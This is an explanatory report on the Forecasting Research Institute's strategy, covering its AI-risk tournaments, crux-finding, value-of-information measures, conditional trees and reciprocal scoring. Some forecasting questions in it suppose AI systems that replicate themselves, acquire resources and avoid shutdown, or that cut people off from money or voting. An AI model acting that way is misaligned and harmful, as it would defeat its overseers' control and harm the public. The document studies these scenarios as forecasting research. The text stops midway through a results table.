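# The Forecasting Research Institute's strategy for making forecasts useful to decision-makers

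## What the Forecasting Research Institute set out to do and how its priorities have changed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to make forecasts accurate and useful on questions where a wrong answer could do great harm, such as the risks from artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded FRI and is its chief scientist. The founders announced it in December 2022. FRI studies judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh whatever evidence they can find and state a probability. Events that have never happened lack the large sets of structured data that meteorologists and financial traders can use.

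### What the earlier tournaments established

Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. The researchers grouped roughly the top 2% into teams, and these forecasters kept beating the others in later years instead of falling back towards the average, as might have been expected. Tetlock called them superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

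A contest like this needs resolvable questions, worded so that nobody can later dispute the answer. "Will the first country recall its ambassador before 1 July?" is resolvable, but "Will relations between the two countries worsen?" is too vague. The contest also needs a score, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

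Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Misreporting always increases the expected penalty by the squared difference between belief and report, here 0.2² = 0.04.

The same formula is of little use for judging forecasts of very unlikely or distant events. Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is ten times too high, but the expected penalty for the error is only 0.009², or 0.000081, and ordinary luck on the other questions would affect the forecaster's score far more. A forecast about the year 2100 can't be scored until then.

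At its launch, the Forecasting Research Institute called this first generation of forecasting research "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap". Tetlock and his co-authors had chosen experimental conditions that would give the cleanest evidence about forecasting itself. They had shown that accuracy can be measured and that some people forecast much more accurately than others. They had not established whether a minister or a foundation could use the results, and the institute's founders conceded that forecasting had not yet fulfilled its promise in that respect.

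### The plan of December 2022

The launch strategy had two parts. The part the founders called foundational aimed to fill gaps in the science: how to handle low-probability events, outcomes that are distant or that no one will ever observe, and topics too complex for a single forecast to capture. The translational part involved asking questions closer to real decisions, using forecasts to map important disagreements, and finding the settings where forecasting helps most.

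The argument behind both prongs was that every decision relies on some prediction, so better predictions should lead to better decisions. This holds only if the predictions answer questions that decision-makers face, which is presumably why the founders wanted the second prong.

FRI had just finished running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which over 200 experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity. It planned four further projects, which have had rather different outcomes.

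The forecasting proficiency test was meant to identify accurate forecasters quickly and cheaply, without waiting for a long record of resolved questions. FRI researchers and academic colleagues built such a test from short reasoning and forecasting tasks. But in April 2026 Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, still counted finding accurate forecasters on AI questions among the field's big unsolved challenges, and FRI was searching for them among the members of its own expert panel.

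In August 2024, FRI published its "AI-risk conditional trees" as a case study. These are diagrams of nearer events that would raise or lower the odds of an AI catastrophe. FRI has also continued to work on ways to judge answers to unresolvable questions, such as reciprocal scoring, which pays skilled forecasters to predict another skilled group's forecasts. It still lists methods for eliciting truthful long-run forecasts among its main activities.

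There is less public evidence of "epistemic audits" than of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) other plans. FRI meant these audits to help an organisation reduce its uncertainty, find the disagreements that bear on what it should do, and guide its decision process. None of the posts FRI published on the Effective Altruism Forum between July 2023 and November 2025 is about such an audit. FRI does advise government agencies and AI companies, mostly in confidence, so it may still use the idea there under another name.

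### Rigour against relevance

Nine months before the launch, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described what they called the trade-off between rigour and relevance, which most of FRI's later work tries to get round. Questions that a tournament can score soon may have little bearing on what a government needs to decide, while those that plainly do bear on it may take decades to resolve, by which time it is too late to act.

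A question can be important without being relevant to a decision. Coefficient Giving, FRI's main funder (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gives the example of an election in its *Request for Proposals*. The election may matter enormously, yet most organisations would learn nothing about what to do if a candidate's chance of winning rose from 45% to 60%. A forecast of emissions under a carbon tax of a given size would be more useful for guiding action.

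Karger and colleagues proposed a portfolio of questions whose weaknesses offset one another. Some of the questions cover early-warning indicators, which are short-run events that a tournament can score and that should also help predict long-run outcomes. Their example is a "4th Industrial Revolution" in which rapid advances in AI cause major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015 experts nominated three early signs of it, after being told to pick signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. The second condition matters because three signs that always move together provide little more information than one.

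The rest of the portfolio relies on intersubjective metrics, which score people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' judgments. These scores are available within days, even for a question about 2050.

This reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. An indicator helps only if it is correlated with the long-run outcome, and nobody can check that correlation if the outcome has never occurred. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest clusters of indicators rest on informed observers' hunches. Skilled forecasters can also agree and be wrong. Karger and colleagues partly accept this, and would treat intersubjective scores as imperfect proxies and trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise, reduce bias or help predict verifiable outcomes.

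They also took up the objection that accuracy falls to chance so quickly the further ahead people forecast that foresight is a poor investment. They replied with a more modest aim. Judging by earlier tournaments, they expected the most useful forecasters to be those who update short-range forecasts and so prompt timely, fairly small changes of policy, and they did not count on anyone seeing decades ahead. This seems the right reply, but it means FRI needs forecasters who notice early that the odds have shifted, and someone in a position to act who is paying attention. Forecasting a world war ten years ahead would be impressive but of little use if the war happened anyway. They therefore wanted the next tournaments to reward people for spotting warning signs and writing explanations that help policymakers act on them, as well as for accuracy.

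### The project cycle

In 2024 FRI drew its work as a cycle that arranges these ideas into steps. To see how the steps connect, suppose a health ministry worries that AI systems could help someone build a dangerous pathogen.

1. The researchers scope the problem. They settle on a long-run outcome, say a man-made epidemic before 2035, and on a decision that depends on it, such as whether to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.
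2. They generate questions about nearer events whose answers would change someone's view of that outcome. One candidate is whether an AI system will match expert virologists at solving laboratory problems by the end of next year.
3. Experts and superforecasters forecast the answers and write down their reasons.
4. The same people forecast the effect of policies. They might put the chance of the epidemic at 2% without compulsory screening and 1% with it, and the ministry could then weigh that one-point difference against the cost of the rule.
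5. The researchers talk to policymakers, who may reply that the ministry has no power to compel screening, or that its real choice lies between two versions of the rule.
6. The researchers start again, with the replies as material for a new round of scoping.

A mistake in one step can undermine the steps after it. If the scoping is wrong, the fourth step produces a careful estimate about a choice nobody faces. Rosenberg judged in 2026 that the field still struggles to fit forecasts of policy effects to what decision-makers need, which is a problem in moving from the fourth step to the fifth. The second and third steps are easier to do in public, and most of what FRI has posted concerns them.

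### The move towards AI

One of the four projects in the launch plan was explicitly about AI. The first large grants had a broader purpose, which was to develop forecasting as a tool for improving public policy and reducing existential risk. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for planning work by Tetlock in October 2021, recommended two grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years, including money for a new forecasting platform. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the award to December 2022 in *Forecasting Research Institute* (2022).

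FRI's forum posts show how the emphasis moved. Ten of them date from July to September 2023, and all ten concern the XPT. Half deal with AI risk or with when advanced AI will arrive, against one on nuclear risk and one on biological risk, so AI was taking the largest share of attention even in the write-up of a tournament about many threats. Over the next two years the other subjects mostly dropped away:

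| Date | Subject of the post |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | A structured debate between people who disagree about AI risk |
| August 2024 | Conditional trees, with AI risk as the case study |
| October 2024 | ForecastBench, a running test of AI systems' forecasting accuracy |
| July 2025 | Biosecurity risks from large language models |
| September 2025 | Near-term accuracy of the XPT forecasts |
| October 2025 | How well language models predict the future |
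| November 2025 | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of expert forecasts |

Six of the seven posts concern AI, either as a subject to forecast or as the forecaster. The forum's readers care about AI more than most people do, so the institute's work as a whole is probably somewhat less focused on AI than the list of posts suggests.

Some grants reflected the same change in priorities. The debate project received $150,000 in March 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2023), to bring superforecasters and AI specialists together and find the arguments behind their disagreements. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for a forecasting benchmark for language models, a collaboration with computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, and $1,071,000 over two years for the panel of AI experts. All three grants came under its programme on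 risks from advanced AI.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest award to FRI, two grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists purposes close to those in the 2022 plan: the methodological challenges of forecasting existential risks, estimates of those risks, and early-warning signals. Open Philanthropy also records two smaller awards, a $75,000 prize for the XPT report and $60,000 for analysing data from past forecasting competitions.

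These awards total about $17.8 million, including $1.3 million (7%) from the three made by the AI programme. Yet Rosenberg said in 2026 that most of FRI's funding had gone to AI-focused projects, such as LEAP and studies of AI's effects on biological risk and the economy, or to automating forecasting, as with ForecastBench. FRI therefore seems to have made the shift largely with money given for forecasting and existential risk in general.

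Rosenberg gives several reasons for it. People already base major decisions on AI forecasts, including what career to follow and what to fund, and many of the claims they hear are extreme. Recording the AI safety community's views alongside those of more typical experts, in a form that can be checked later, should help show how far to trust each. Now is an unusually good time to do this, because serious people disagree so widely about 2030 that the next few years should settle much of the disagreement. He also finds that people who work on AI are more willing than most to use numerical forecasts.

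He favors automation mostly because he expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. A policy researcher could then ask the exact question they need answered and supply confidential documents as background. AI systems would also produce the huge numbers of conditional forecasts (the probability of one event given that another happens) that researchers need to find out which events matter. Human forecasters find this work tedious. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

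The available funding has since shifted towards AI too. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. FRI had turned towards AI well before that, so the closure cannot explain the turn, but it does make a return to general forecasting research harder to fund. It also means that FRI has to compete with other spending on AI. Rosenberg accepts that funders should now make that comparison, while others dispute how much FRI's work has achieved.

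FRI's descriptions of itself have changed less than its projects. In 2022 its purpose was "advancing the science of forecasting for the public good", and most of the statement listed what forecasters did not yet know how to do. In the 2026 version of *About FRI*, the purpose is "to improve decision-making on high-stakes issues". Instead of gaps, it lists what FRI produces: expert panels, new methods for outcomes that are hard to forecast, and forecasts of what policies would do. AI appears in the first two items. It still mentions bioweapons and nuclear risk, with nuclear policy as the example for the third item. It does not mention automation, although Rosenberg expects tools and tests for AI-made forecasts to become a much larger part of the work.

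FRI's work on AI forecasting has grown quickly. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Robert de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the two are statistically indistinguishable. In September it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophic-risk forecasts made by a group of AI models.

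The problems that FRI staff described to Alexander in November 2026 look a lot like those in the translational prong of 2022, but with AI systems as the forecasters. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and it is preparing to measure this again. It also wants to know whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation. For example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad, in which case a slump after its victory would not show that its policies were harmful. Researchers cannot rerun history, so FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

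The remaining problem on the list is forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated the speed of AI every year; in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Rosenberg has been disappointed by how typical experts and superforecasters do on questions about AI capabilities. FRI has moved towards the subject where a good general forecasting record seems to matter least, so it now looks within LEAP for people with a good record on AI in particular.

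## Finding the questions that would change people's minds

A short-run question helps with a long-run risk only if its answer would change what people think about the risk. FRI ran into this problem in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The incentives rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

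The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000.

Four months of argument hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that people look for evidence confirming what they already believe once there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support, they point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The first of these findings also fits a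 more charitable reading, in which people expect much the same from the next few years and disagree about what comes afterwards. Track records don't settle the matter, since FRI later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, as it reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### A second attempt, with fewer people and more time

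In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people and AI as the only topic. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The results are also relevant to a criticism of XPT that Scott Alexander made that July. He suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions wasn't enough.

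The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff or others in the effective altruism movement. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are earlier events that would substantially change someone's forecast on the ultimate question if they happened or failed to happen.

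The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this slight convergence owed something to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave as their reason the response of policymakers and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. (The size of the gap says little about opinion in general, because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly.)

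Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main explanation. At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other camp gave. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone was very hard and would require many things to go wrong. The sceptics knew that the concerned group regarded alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as difficult and unsolved. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can list an argument without understanding it well. But the complaint that XPT participants simply hadn't heard the other side now looks much weaker.

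### How to measure what a question is worth

To compare cruxes, FRI needed a number for how much each one mattered. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues suggested using reciprocal scoring to judge which questions were informative. The later studies calculate a question's value from each forecaster's own probabilities.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of some disaster at 3% and gives a certain warning sign a 10% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, she would raise her forecast to 12%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 2%. To be consistent, the average of these two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current forecast, and it does: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%. Her expected rises and falls therefore cancel out, so a useful measure has to count the size of each change regardless of direction. Her expected absolute change is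 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points.

A more dramatic sign might have a 0.1% chance of appearing and raise her forecast to 50% if it did. Its absence would lower the forecast by only about 0.05 percentage points, and the expected change is about 0.09 points. FRI calls events like this "red flags" and lists them separately. They matter to anyone watching for danger, but a forecaster can expect to learn very little by asking about them.

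FRI's own measure, the value of information (VOI), also weights each change by its probability, but it measures the size of the change differently. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new forecast p from an old forecast q is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

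Write U for the ultimate question, c for the crux happening and ¬c for its not happening. P(U|c) is then the conditional forecast of U given c. In the version that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, explain,

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c)‖P(U)).

The highest possible VOI comes from learning the answer to U itself. It equals −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U)), the entropy of the forecast, which measures its uncertainty. FRI divides a question's VOI by this maximum and reports the result as a percentage. This makes results comparable between forecasters, since one who gives U a 0.1% chance has much less uncertainty to resolve than one who gives it 25%.

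In the invented example, the likelier sign scores 7.3% of the maximum and the dramatic one 0.8%. The likelier sign's score is nine times as high, compared with nineteen times on the simple measure, because the divergence gives extra weight to large changes. FRI chose a logarithmic measure partly because it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence is almost nine times larger for the second move, and the first scores higher only after each divergence is divided by its maximum.

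The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. It is how much they disagree now minus how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer to the crux. FRI measures disagreement by the divergences between their two forecasts in both directions. A positive VOD means the answer should bring their forecasts closer together, and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart.

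### How much of the gap the cruxes explained

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour each on four. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

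FRI ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant and used the middle pair as its worked example. The sceptic put the ultimate risk at 0.2%, and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. The sceptic gave the METR finding a 15% chance, and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. FRI combined these two chances into 22% by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

- If METR reports the finding, the sceptic hardly moves and the concerned participant goes up to 30.5%. The gap widens to about 30 points.
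- If it does not, the concerned participant comes down to 19.4%, and the gap narrows to about 19 points.

On FRI's measure, resolving the best crux it found would reduce the expected disagreement by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translate into 1.2 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a fall of about 1.0 point. Either way, roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain. FRI did not ask how people would update if several cruxes came true together, so a combination might explain more.

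Most of the expected narrowing in the disagreement would come from METR not reporting these abilities by 2030, which would lead the concerned group to lower its forecast slightly. The median sceptic would raise their forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR did report them, but gave that only a 1% chance.

For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would update if, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would update if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The second question had no informational value for the median sceptic and was the most likely to widen the camps' disagreement, with a VOD of about −10%. It is sensible to take notice when people whose judgment you trust change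 their minds, but these questions are poor warning signs because they leave open what would make those people do so.

Several questions on popular topics of public debate scored zero for the median member of both camps, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Some of these questions scored zero because of their wording. Both camps cared whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but a question about four peer-reviewed papers demonstrating this scored zero, and some participants thought such papers would be easy to produce.

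The two groups disagreed more about the period after 2030. Both thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics put most of it later.

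The two groups also had differences of worldview that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived. Such different starting points can lead people to interpret the same event in opposite ways. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would think an AI catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their forecasts.

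### Conditional trees

Meanwhile, FRI was developing its conditional trees, which start with one expert at a time. Each event in a tree is labeled with the factor by which it would raise or lower the probability of the ultimate outcome. McCaslin and colleagues tried the method between May 2022 and October 2023, using extinction caused by AI by 2100 as the outcome.

1. *Interview.* A researcher explains the idea in about ten minutes and asks for the expert's current probability of extinction. The whole conversation takes an hour.
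2. *Candidate events.* The expert suggests events that could happen by 2030, have at least a 10% chance and would raise that probability a lot. The expert picks the best one and gives a new probability, supposing that it happens. They then repeat the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070.
3. *Resolvable wording.* FRI's question writers, not the expert, turn each idea into a resolvable question. One of the finished questions resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or do one of several similar things.
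4. *Conditional forecasts.* Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
5. *Ranking.* FRI calculates each question's percentage of maximum VOI and keeps the best.

To join several questions into one tree, forecasters must also consider every combination of answers, and four questions have sixteen. When superforecasters did this for four of their best questions, their average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. They would multiply that estimate by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did.

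The 10% floor in the second step was meant to keep red flags out, but it only partly worked. The interviewers noticed that people still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events. The question writers sometimes loosened an event's threshold afterwards to make it more likely.

### Testing the questions

From 24 interviews, 21 with experts and three with superforecasters, FRI wrote 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about AI risk, gave each one a snap judgment of about a minute. FRI used these ratings to help choose a shortlist, on which the same eight people spent about 20 minutes per question. FRI compared 13 questions from the trees with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The three highest scorers from each source were:

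| Question | Source | Mean percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | Trees | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement or similar basics by 2030 | Trees | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Trees | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
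| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and forecasters the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

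The comparison was a little unfair to the platforms. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, platform users forecast whatever interests them and are not looking for indicators of extinction. Most of the tree questions had also been filtered for informativeness with help from the same eight forecasters, whereas FRI picked the platform questions mainly for popularity. FRI had collected 265 platform questions in all, and filtering those in the same way might have turned up some good ones. The ninefold figure is therefore evidence that interviewing, writing and filtering together work better than picking popular questions, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the interviews.

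With eight raters, one person can decide a question's rank. The question about AI systems cutting people off from basics had an average score of 3.55%, but one forecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The forecaster with the high score gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Removing that rating would lower the average for all the 2030 tree questions by roughly a third. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so the order within the tree questions is not very reliable.

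The filter's reliance on snap judgments is also a weakness, and it probably threw away some good questions. Every forecaster who answered the revenue question in the one-minute round gave it a value of zero, but after more thought the group ranked it second among the 2030 questions. FRI had colleagues stand in for the experts in the filter, and they predicted the experts' views badly. Real experts rated a question about AI making purchases on its own second among the 2030 questions, though FRI had drawn it at random from the low scorers.

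How much a question would change people's minds also depends on who they are. The experts' best question, whether the world would still lack an aligned, human-level AI system by 2070, scored 14.7% of the maximum for them but 0.4% for the superforecasters. A ministry choosing which indicators to watch would get different lists from the two groups, though both ranked the question about AI cutting people off from basic necessities first among those for 2030.

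The full procedure took a great deal of work, and experts were happy to give an hour's interview but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it only for important topics with ample research funding. For other uses, they suggest writing one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. FRI now also hopes that language models will supply conditional forecasts.

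### Whether people can predict their own changes of mind

VOI depends on how accurately people can forecast their own reactions to events that have not happened, and there is little evidence on this. FRI's participants often struggled even to make these forecasts consistent. Some gave answers implying that the crux and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone, with or without the crux, which is impossible, and the survey prompted them to revise.

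Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who answered both surveys raised their estimates of the risk of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. On average, the superforecasters had expected only two of the fifteen events they rated in the main analysis to raise their forecasts that much. None of the rated questions had reached its deadline by then. Events in the meantime may have persuaded the two, or thinking through sixteen scenarios may have. The sample is small, but it suggests that the lists leave out much of what changes people's minds.

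The direct test is to ask the same people again once the answers are known. McCaslin and colleagues proposed doing this from 2030, when the first questions in their longer survey reach their deadlines. A few of the 75 original questions have deadlines as early as 2027, but they were not included in that survey. A question could resolve "yes" early if the event happens, but a "no" has to wait for the deadline, and most of the agreement expected from the METR crux comes from a "no". None of FRI's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum between August 2024 and November 2025 is about such a follow-up, so there is still no public evidence that views change as the forecasters predicted.

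A subject whose questions resolve sooner would give an earlier indication. FRI has run a conditional-trees experiment on baseball games, whose outcomes are known within hours, but McCaslin and colleagues left the comparison with the AI results for later work.

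## Getting credible answers when the outcome is distant or can never be observed

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it. FRI can instead pay skilled forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, look at who has been right about nearer events, or ask AI systems.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out the first method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

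Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so the prize by itself does not favour the careful answer. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure. Then they can win only by answering 500 million, so they have a reason to do the modelling too.

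In the paper's more general model, each forecaster receives a signal θᵢ, which is the true answer θ plus a random error that shrinks with effort. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average, f̄. Effort also lowers her payoff. Her best report is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say. If the others report honestly, both equal θᵢ, so her best report is θᵢ. A larger prize, π, makes more effort worthwhile.

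The term α measures how much she cares about being right for its own sake. It can be small, but if it were zero, everyone could add ten million to their honest estimate and nobody would lose by it. The model also assumes that the errors are independent and centred on the truth. If all the forecasters have read the same misleading study, they can report honestly, agree closely and win prizes even though their answer is wrong.

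Karger and colleagues suggest remedies for several other problems. Friends on opposite teams could agree on a number in advance, so organisers should keep the membership secret or use more than two teams. To discourage lazy answers, organisers should pick people who value their reputations and make them post their reasoning. Forecasters who know something the other team probably doesn't have a reason to ignore it, but a larger team is more likely to find the same information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Forecasters may also shade their answers towards a bias they expect in the others, so Karger and colleagues propose recruiting only people with good records. This works if those records indicate how accurate people will be on the question being asked.

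The first of the paper's two studies tested whether the method makes forecasts less accurate. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten outcomes for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, in another to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third by lottery. The scores below are in standard deviations, relative to the lottery group's mean error, and lower is better.

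| Group | People | Median score, central estimate | Median score, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse when people also had to say how uncertain they were (p = 0.03). Both methods clearly beat the lottery.

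This is good evidence about forecasts for the end of the month, but little evidence about forecasts for 2100. The reciprocal group was trying to match superforecasters who were competing for accuracy prizes, so its target still depended on real outcomes. On a question about 2100, each team can be scored only against the other team's forecasts. Anyone in the study could also look up last week's cases or oil price, which made predicting good forecasters' answers almost the same task as predicting the outcome. Over decades, nobody has a record that shows who the good forecasters are, and the available evidence may mislead all of them in the same direction. The prize gives people a reason to be honest and work hard, but their forecasts can still be wrong if nobody has the knowledge the question requires.

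The second study shows how this can happen. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, with and without various policies. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021 (1 would mean identical rankings). The policy effects could not be checked later, but the forecasts of total deaths could, and they were too low despite the teams' agreement about the policies. For 2020, the pooled median was 280,000 deaths, and the recorded figure was just under 379,000, near the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021, they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

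In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Alexander raised a different doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021). When he looked into COVID-19 measures himself, he found one paper clearly the best, and he thought forecasters might well have chosen the same paper and reported its results.

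A fair test would compare reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions that take five or ten years to resolve. If the reciprocal group's accuracy fell further below the other group's on longer-range questions, the method would have failed at the job FRI wants it for. The XPT results already give some reason for concern. A superforecaster paid to match other superforecasters would have won a prize by putting extinction from AI near 0.4%, and an expert paid to match other experts would have won one by putting it near 3%, though at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

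### Looking at who has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the 172 XPT questions had known answers, and FRI checked the forecasts against them. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
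| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

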